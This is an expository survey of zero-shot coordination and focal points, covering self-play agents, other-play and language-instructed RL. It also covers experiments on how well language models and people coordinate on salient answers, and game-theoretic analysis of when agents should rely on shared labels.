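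The simplest hint is a copy of the target. If the hinter doesn't have one, a card with the same number or letter may work. People can also infer the target from what the hinter did not show. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter shows 3C. 3C shares no number or letter with either of the guesser's cards, but a hinter who meant 1B would have shown 1B, so the target is probably 2A.

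Game-playing networks usually take in what the agent observes and return a score for each action. The features of the actions are not part of the input, so the network has no direct way to see that showing a 2B resembles a 2B in the other hand. Ma and colleagues therefore built a network that takes one action at a time and includes its features in the input:

Q<sub>k</sub> = F( mean( Attention(O<sub>1</sub>, …, O<sub>n</sub>, A<sub>k</sub>) ) ).

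O<sub>1</sub> to O<sub>n</sub> are the cards the agent observes, and A<sub>k</sub> is the card it would show or choose by taking action *k*. The attention step compares every card with every other, which makes shared features easy to detect. A small ordinary network, F, turns the average of the results into Q<sub>k</sub>, the estimated value of action *k*. The agent repeats this calculation for each action.

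The agents learned through ordinary self-play, without human data. The program shuffled the order of the cards so that agents couldn't use a card's position as a code.

| Agents | Own partner | Agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Attention, without action features | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Attention, with action features: all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Only runs that match similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
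| Only runs that match dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Other-play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Off-belief learning fails because the rules give hints no literal meaning. Any card can be a hint for any target, so a guesser who infers nothing from the hinter's choice learns nothing from the hint. Ma and colleagues used an ordinary network for both off-belief learning and other-play, so their comparison doesn't show how well either method would do with action features.

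Other-play could preserve the resemblance between cards if the designer chose the relabellings carefully. If every 1 becomes a 3 in both hands, cards that matched still match. But the reward depends only on the guesser's cards, so relabelling the hinter's cards separately is also a symmetry of the game. An agent trained with these separate relabellings as well can't use the resemblance.

### The test with ten students

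Ma and colleagues had ten university students each give hints in 15 random games. Other students then guessed the targets from these hints, and so did agents that had learned to match similar cards. The players weren't told whether a guess was right, so they couldn't adapt to each other.

The students guessed correctly in 75% of games and the similarity-matching agents in 77%. These agents chose the same card as the human guesser 81% of the time, compared with 41% for agents with an ordinary network, which did little better than chance. The similarity-matching agents also did better with hinters whom other people found easy to understand. The group was small. The agents only interpreted hints, so the test doesn't show how well people would understand hints from an agent.

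It also leaves out half the problem, because the researchers had to choose which agents to test. In other runs, the same network learned to show the card that had least in common with the target. Mixed pairs score close to zero, well below chance, because each agent takes the other's hints to mean the opposite. An even split between the two kinds would give an average cross-play score of about ¼ × 0.77 + ¼ × 0.71 = 0.37, which matches the score for all runs together.

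Comparing actions with observations therefore reduces a very large number of codes to two, but the choice between them is still left to chance. Relabelling both hands in the same way wouldn't help, because it leaves both "choose the most similar card" and "choose the least similar card" unchanged.

In this version of the game, designers could choose between the two rules by their scores. Agents that match similar cards average 0.82 with their own partners, and the others average 0.72, probably because an identical card identifies the target exactly, whereas four of the nine kinds of card have nothing in common with any given card. Designers who each trained several agents and kept the highest scorer would usually get the rule that people use.

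That wouldn't work in a second version, in which each player holds three cards numbered from 0 to 19. Ma and colleagues gave nearby numbers similar encodings. Some agents learned to sort both hands in the same order and match them up, so that with hands of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, a hint of 1 meant 2. Others sorted one hand in reverse. Both kinds scored over 0.9 when paired with their own kind, so the scores give no reason to prefer either rule. A person would probably find the first rule more natural, but Ma and colleagues tested people only on the version with letters.

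The encoding also mattered. When Ma and colleagues gave every number an unrelated code, the two groups didn't form, and agents from different runs averaged only 0.36. The agents had no human data, but people had designed their original input so that 4 looked more like 5 than like 17.

### Showing or telling the agent what people do

A few recorded hints from people would probably be enough to show that they match similar cards. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich that uses a small amount of observed behaviour to steer self-play towards the convention of the group an agent will join. This can also teach an agent conventions that don't stand out, such as which side of the road to drive on. But it requires observations of the group, which zero-shot coordination assumes are unavailable.

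A person can also describe the convention in words. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, train an agent to follow a written instruction. A program describes the situation and the possible actions in words, and a language model estimates how well each action fits the instruction. The agent still learns from the game's rewards, but it chooses the action that maximises

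Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a | τ).

Q is the expected reward from taking action *a* after history τ, p is the probability the language model gives to that action, and λ controls how much that probability counts. If two conventions earn the same reward, the second term favours the one that fits the instruction.

Hu and Sadigh first tried this in a small game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1. Alice can see the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the values, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table, now worth −1. A natural solution is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number, but many arbitrary codes score just as well.

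Agents trained without an instruction learned such codes. When the researchers told Bob to select the same number as his partner, all ten runs reached the natural solution. The instruction didn't cover when to stop, and the language model was too weak to infer it, so the agents learned this from the rewards.

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions, one telling the agent to treat colour hints as a signal to play and the other to treat rank hints that way. They described all five colour hints in the same words, so the language model couldn't favour red over blue. They also started training from a level-1 off-belief agent. The instruction therefore only had to settle the choice between colours and ranks, which ordinary other-play leaves open.

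Ten people then played three games each, and a lost game scored zero. They averaged 9.80 points with an agent trained without an instruction and 7.80 with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen. When they had read the agent's instruction, they averaged 18.70 and lost one game in ten. The standard errors are between 2 and 3.4, so the first two averages are too close to distinguish, but the improvement from reading the instruction is large.

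The plain-English instruction helped because both partners knew the same rule before they met. It did not make the agent's behaviour obvious to people who hadn't read it. Sharing a rule in advance can be very useful in practice, but it replaces tacit coordination with communication. All the agents, including those without an instruction, scored nearly 24 with agents from other runs of the same method, so high cross-play scores again did not predict success with people.

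The language models in these experiments are long out of date and were used only to guide a separate agent. Newer models can play simple coordination games directly. They were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may already be able to identify what people find salient.

### How well do language models match each other?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group could give any valid answer, a second tried to match another player's answer, and a third tried to differ. People played with other people, and models played with other models. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

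| Players | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Players who ignored labels would almost never match on a request such as "name a city". Different language models without any joint training matched over half the time when they tried to.

The models also changed their answers when they were trying to match. They answered 1 only 5.8% of the time when they could name any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they were trying to match. Mehta and colleagues found a similar change in people. When the models were trying to match on a letter of the alphabet, they chose E half the time. E is the most common letter in English text, which is a sensible basis for agreement, though a person might use a different one.

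Telling the models that their partner was "another person" changed the reasoning they wrote down but had almost no effect on how often copies of the same model agreed. The experiment never paired a model with a person, so it can't show whether the models' answers would have matched people's.

Aharon and colleagues compared models and people more closely, using questions that Bardsley and colleagues had given to players in Amsterdam and Nottingham (14 questions from each city). Depending on the task, the models picked an option freely, guessed another player's choice or tried to match it. The study covers more than 20 models, but the main results are for seven large ones from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked each model each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

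The table gives the coordination index when players tried to match, scaled so that random choice scores 1. Each model column combines the answers of several models from one family. The "culture" columns show the effect of telling the models that they and their partner came from the relevant city and asking them to decide accordingly.

| Questions | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture | Qwen, culture |
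|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models from one family did about as well as people or better. The weaker Nottingham result mentioned earlier comes from combining all seven models. The families evidently differ in what they treat as salient. The culture prompt raised the combined group to the human level or above in both cities.

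Two other prompts had little effect on the combined group. One recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. The other listed four properties from earlier work by Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster that can make an option stand out: being the only one with some feature, the only one lacking some feature, in the centre, or at an extreme. People used most of these on the Nottingham questions, while GPT-oss-120B relied heavily on central options.

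Giving the GPT-oss models more time to reason didn't help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list. Because the order was random, two copies that did this could easily choose different options.

### Do language models notice what people notice?

Models can agree with each other on an option that people seldom choose. The answers to four of the Nottingham questions show how this happens.

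| Options | People, when guessing or matching | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Mostly split between two options; Saturday night with the culture prompt |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually the first on the list; Ontario when told to find the most different |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
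| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Often chocolate; "nothing" when told to find the most different |

The question about places shows how the coordination index can mislead. When trying to match, models told to find the most different option scored 2.86 and people scored 2.88. But the models chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, while most people chose Florida, so models and people would have coordinated badly with each other despite their similar scores.

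To measure agreement between people and a model, Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. In the matching task, mixing the answers lowered the index by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. With the culture prompt, it fell by 0.09 and 0.49.

These figures put a limit on how well a person and the model could match. Suppose half of the mixed answers came from people. Two answers drawn at random are then both from people a quarter of the time, both from the model a quarter of the time, and one from each half the time. People alone scored 2.18 in Nottingham, so the mixture scored about 1.31. Even if the model agreed with itself no more often than chance, the index for a person paired with the model would be

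2 × 1.31 − ½ × 2.18 − ½ × 1 = 1.03,

which is about what random choice gives. If the model agreed with itself more than that, the result would be lower still. The same calculation gives at most 1.2 for Amsterdam. With the culture prompt, the limit for Nottingham rises to about 1.8, still below the score for two people. The samples contained only 50 answers each, so these limits are rough, but they suggest that this model was a poor partner for the people of Nottingham unless it knew where they came from.

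The model did much better in a game based on distance. In the Bargaining Table, two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several discs. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc either to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Students had played the game in an earlier experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues, so Aharon and colleagues could pair a model with the students' recorded choices.

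Pairs of students earned a combined 51.5 points on average over ten games. When GPT-oss-120B replaced the first player, the combined score rose to 60.8. A simple rule that assigns each disc to the nearer player raised it to 65.6, while a player who claimed every disc lowered it to 26.4. Distance doesn't affect the payoffs, so it is strictly a label, and the model seems to have used it much as people do. The smaller GPT-oss-20B was a much worse partner, and the students paired with it averaged 18.8 points instead of 32.0.

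In a more practical task, Aharon and colleagues gave models maps of 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked where each hiker was likely to be. Prompts about salient places, such as trail junctions and shorelines, improved the average prediction by at most 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had been found near a salient feature, the best prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing the true location, so a rescuer wouldn't know in advance which cases these were. A lost hiker may not be trying to coordinate with anybody, which makes this a weaker test of focal points than the two games.

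### Do language models need label-free training?

Training a language model to ignore all labels would remove the ability that lets different models name the same city more than half the time. It would also stop a model from choosing Saturday night or assigning a disc to the nearer player. This would be a serious loss for partners who share a language and see the same options.

Language models also respond to details that people ignore or that partners may not share. Aharon and colleagues' models often chose whichever option came first. Ballestero and colleagues avoided this problem by asking open questions, which have no list of options. The models that Hayler and colleagues tested were also sensitive to the wording and language of a game's description.

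A designer could train models to ignore only these details by shuffling the options and varying the wording without changing what each option means. This would be other-play with a restricted list of relabellings, like the row of levers where reflection is the only relabelling allowed. None of these studies trained a model this way. Shuffling would discourage a model from taking the first option, but the model could still choose 1979 for being prime, wherever it appears in the list.

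Telling a model more about its partner can create new mistakes. When Aharon and colleagues asked GPT-oss-120B to answer as somebody from Nottingham and gave it plenty of time to reason, it often chose the year 1978, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. It also chose red, the club's colour, from a list of colours. But most people in Nottingham who were guessing a partner's choice of year had picked 2000.

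## When should an agent use a label, and when should it ignore it?

Two agents can use a label to coordinate. If both can see that one lever is red, and each expects the other to choose by colour, they can both pull it. The same rule is useless if "red" is only a name inside one team's program. An agent therefore has to judge how likely its partner is to share a label and act on it, and how much it would give up by relying on that label.

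### Private labels, public labels and the cases in between

Treutlein and colleagues proved that no shared algorithm can beat the best other-play return when each designer receives the levers in an independent random order. With nine equal levers, the best possible result is to match one time in nine.

The labels fail here because they are shuffled independently for each player. If somebody shuffles the levers once and shows both players the same result, the numbers are still meaningless, but the players can match every time by both pulling lever 1.

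At the other extreme, the labels are *common knowledge*. Both players see them, both know that the other sees them, both know that the other knows this, and so on. If it is also common knowledge that the red lever stands out, a pair that ignores the colour wastes useful information.

Labels can distinguish players as well as options. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, point out that two anonymous players can't follow advice that assigns them different actions, because neither knows which action to take. If everybody knows that one player is a man and the other a woman, an adviser can give each a different instruction.

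Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose two developers use the same numbering for the nine equal levers with probability *c*, and otherwise number them independently. If each agent pulls the lever it knows as lever 1, they match with probability c + (1 − c)/9. This is better than choosing at random whenever *c* is above zero. But if the game also has a 0.9 lever, using the numbers is better than choosing that lever only when *c* exceeds about 0.89.

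Sugden (1995), whose theory Blume and Gneezy summarise, studied players who know how labels arise but not which labels their partner has. Each player looks for the rule that, if both followed it, would most often turn their private descriptions of the options into matching choices. Sugden argues that people from a common culture often have a single best rule, because some descriptions are much more common than others.

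### Is ignoring labels necessary, or enough?

Two players who both ignore labels can still fail to coordinate. In the game with two levers and two rounds, "repeat" and "switch" both ignore labels, but if the players match in the first round and then one repeats while the other switches, they won't match in the second.

If both players list the options in the same order, each can choose the first of those tied for best, and their choices will match whatever the order is. For example, two agents that read the same English text can use alphabetical order.

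Ignoring labels also doesn't make an agent compatible with every partner, and no other strategy could. If one partner always pulls lever 3 and another always pulls lever 7, an agent that meets one of them for a single round, without knowing which, can't be sure of a match. Other-play agents can coordinate with partners that have different labels if those partners have reached the same solution, which depends on how they were trained. In the ten-lever game, other-play agents pull the 0.9 lever, so they earn nothing with a self-play agent, which never pulls it.

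A shared ranking is itself an arbitrary convention, which is one objection to using it. Instead of agreeing on lever 3, the designers have to agree on a ranking that puts lever 3 first, and another ranking would have worked just as well. But other-play also depends on agreement. The 0.9 lever gives a reward only if the partner has reasoned in the same way, and the designers need compatible lists of symmetries and ways of breaking ties. One ranking rule can also settle the choice in many games, as a tie-breaking function can.

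The objection is more serious when designers can't agree on a rule beforehand, because they then need a principle that each would arrive at alone. Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people have such principles. In the simplest version of their game, two players each demand a high or a low payment in every round. If the demands differ, the player who demanded the high payment gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. The players have no names or marks to tell them apart, so they have to choose at random until their demands differ. After that, they can be told apart by what they chose in that round.

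They also need a plan for sharing the larger payment. If whoever got it first kept getting it, both would hold out for it at the start and waste rounds, so the most efficient plans give patient players equal totals. Many plans do this. The players could alternate, so that one of them gets high, low, high, low. Or the larger payment could always go to whoever is behind when later payments count for slightly less. The player who gets the larger payment first would then receive high, low, low, high, low, high, high, low in the first eight rounds.

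The second plan is the most efficient for very patient players. The first is the simplest, if simplicity means that a machine with very few internal states can carry it out. No machine with a fixed number of states can produce the second sequence, although its rule is short. In experiments with two and three players, people nearly always took turns.

People can arrive at the same principle without discussing it, but the rules of the game don't require them to value simplicity or to measure it by counting states. Kuzmics and colleagues treat the choice of principle as an empirical question. A program with a different measure of simplicity could reach a different plan by the same reasoning, so reasoning about principles rather than plans helps only if the partners' principles already have something in common.

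### What a partly shared language allows

Partners may share enough language to describe some options but not others. *Coordination and Learning with a Partial Language* (Blume, 1998) starts from the idea that language will be incomplete in a rich and changing environment, which encourages people to rely on its structure. It shows that players can use structure that is common knowledge to express new things, even if they begin without a common language.

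Blume and Gneezy's five-sector disc is an example. One of its three white sectors lies between the two black ones. The table shows how well two players can do, depending on what they both recognise as a matter of common knowledge.

| What both players recognise | Relabellings that preserve it | Best chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 1/5 |
| Colours only | 12 | 1/2 |
| Order around the disc only | 10 | 1/5 |
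| Colours and order | 2 | 1 |

Twelve relabellings preserve colour, because there are 2 ways to rearrange the black sectors and 6 ways to rearrange the white ones. Ten preserve order, namely the five rotations, each seen from the front or the back. Only two preserve both. One changes nothing, and the other is a flip that swaps the two black sectors and leaves the white sector between them in place. Order alone doesn't help and colour alone gives only an even chance, but together they single out the white sector between the black ones. A designer could train agents to choose that sector by using other-play with just these two relabellings.

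Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show that the symmetry structures consistent with a game's payoffs, which represent different ways of seeing the game, form a *lattice*. This means that any two structures have a closest common refinement, which includes the distinctions in both, and a closest common simplification, which keeps only the distinctions they share. The simplification is a natural place for partners who notice different things to look for common ground. If one player sees only the disc's colours and the other sees both colours and order, they share the colours. The best choice is then a black sector, which gives an even chance of a match.

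Blume's theory assumes that the shared structure is common knowledge, but people may doubt whether a stranger sees what they see. Blume and Gneezy tested this with students at the Technion in Israel. Some students played with a partner, while others played against themselves by choosing a sector twice, with the disc randomly rotated between choices. On the first choice, 17 of the 30 students playing against themselves picked the special sector, compared with 11 of the 30 who had a partner.

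Some students had probably noticed the special sector but didn't trust a partner to notice it. The difference between these two groups could be chance, but the evidence is much stronger when Blume and Gneezy add 80 players from a later session. In an earlier experiment, they used a disc with nine sectors, two of them marked. Nobody chose the special sector, even though the players had all the information they needed to identify it.

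### How strong does a label have to be?

The lever game gives a way to measure this. Suppose one of the nine levers that pay 1 is red. Each player pulls it with probability *q* and otherwise chooses evenly among the other eight. Their average return is

q² + (1 − q)²/8.

This is better than a unique lever worth *r*, which both players could pull with certainty, if *q* is above

(1 + √(72r − 8))/9.

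| Value of the unique lever | Probability of pulling the red lever must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.12 | 0.20 |
| No unique lever | 0.11 |

Few labels are strong enough to beat the 0.9 lever. But if the unique lever were worth only 0.12, other-play agents would still pull it, even though a label that attracts just over one player in five would do better. If there is no unique lever, even a moderately strong label is valuable. When each player pulls the red lever half the time, they earn 0.28 on average, compared with 0.11 from choosing at random.

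The formula assumes that both players are equally unsure about the label. An agent that expects its partner to pull the red lever more than one time in nine, and to spread its other choices evenly over the other eight, should pull the red lever every time. It then matches with probability *q*, so with a partner who pulls the red lever half the time, it earns 0.5 instead of 0.28. If both players reason like this, both always pull the red lever and earn 1. Similar reasoning may explain why so many more people in Mehta and colleagues' experiment named 1990 when trying to match.

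### What if some partners ignore labels?

An agent may not know whether its partner uses labels. Suppose a share *m* of possible partners pull the 0.9 lever, and each of the others pulls the red lever with probability *q*. Pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9m on average, and pulling the red one earns q(1 − m). The 0.9 lever is therefore the better choice when

m > q/(0.9 + q).

If *q* is 0.9, the 0.9 lever is the better choice only if more than half of the partners pull it. If *q* is 0.5, 36% is enough. Even when everybody else always pulls the red lever, the threshold is only 53%.

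Neither lever is a safe default, because the 0.9 lever earns nothing if no partner pulls it and the red lever earns nothing if every partner pulls the 0.9 lever. When *q* is 0.9, an agent that doesn't know *m* can toss a coin between the two levers and earn 0.45 on average with any population. For a single meeting with a known *q*, the agent needs only its average estimate of *m*, because both levers' returns are linear in *m*.

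An agent can use evidence about how people choose instead of guessing. Only 13.5% of the students in Trento chose the €9 circle, well below the 36% needed to make it the better choice even if the other students chose between the €10 circles at random. An agent playing with them should therefore choose a €10 circle. In Amsterdam, where the game had much the same structure, large majorities chose the option worth slightly less than the rest, so an agent playing there should choose it too.

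Blume and Gneezy found the same reversal in a single game. At the University of California, San Diego, they let one member of each pair choose between taking $6 and playing the disc game, which paid each player $10 for a match. In one session, the other members didn't know that anybody had this choice. Of these 80 players, 18 chose the special sector and 56 chose a black one. A partner would have matched them 22.5% of the time by choosing the special sector and 35% by choosing a black one.

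In another session with the same disc, the second players knew about the choice. When asked what they would do if their partner turned down the $6, 45 of 77 chose the special sector and 31 chose a black one. The special sector would now match 58% of the time and a black one only 20%. The second players could infer that a partner who turned down $6 had probably noticed the special sector, because two people who both choose a black sector earn only $5 each on average. Even so, a partner who turned down the $6 and chose the special sector would have earned about $5.84 on average, slightly less than the $6 they gave up.

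### Which way should a designer lean?

Ignoring labels makes most sense when a designer knows little about the partners or problems an agent will meet. Hu and colleagues give the example of cars from several firms meeting new traffic situations every day. An other-play agent needs to know the rules of a game and its symmetries, whereas an agent that uses labels also needs to know what its partners will notice, which is hard to predict even for familiar kinds of label. Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that people overlooked an obvious odd one out when the other options were famous.

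Designers may also overestimate how widely others share their labels. Blume and Gneezy suggest that people who have spotted the special sector may be unable to imagine a partner who hasn't, an error known as the "curse of knowledge". Someone who works with the same numbered list every day could easily make the same mistake.

The case for using labels is strongest when the partner is a person and the payoffs don't distinguish the options. With nine equal levers, pulling the red one is no worse than choosing at random unless the partner tends to avoid red. A partner who can't see the colour and chooses at random will still match the agent one time in nine. In the ten-lever game, by contrast, an agent that pulls the red lever gives up a chance of earning 0.9.

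Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if designers could predict human partners accurately, an agent would only need to learn a best response to them. The best response to someone who relies on labels generally has to use them too. Hu and colleagues don't take this approach because most research on predicting human decisions covers only very simple situations.

A cautious designer could look for the best policies under other-play and use labels only to choose among them. The agent would pull the red lever when there are nine equal levers, and the 0.9 lever when there is one. This rule still ignores some useful labels. In the game with two levers and two rounds, partners who both see that one lever is red could pull it each time and earn 2. But "always pull the red lever" averages 0 under other-play, so the agent would reject it for a policy worth 0.5.

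An agent can use some labels and ignore others. Hu and colleagues give "should we drive on the left or the right?" as an example of a symmetry that agents have no good way to break. On a public road, the law has already broken it, and every carmaker knows the law. A car should therefore use the labels "left" and "right", since treating them as interchangeable would be dangerous. The same car should ignore its maker's private numbering of the lanes, because relying on it would prevent coordination with other makers' cars.
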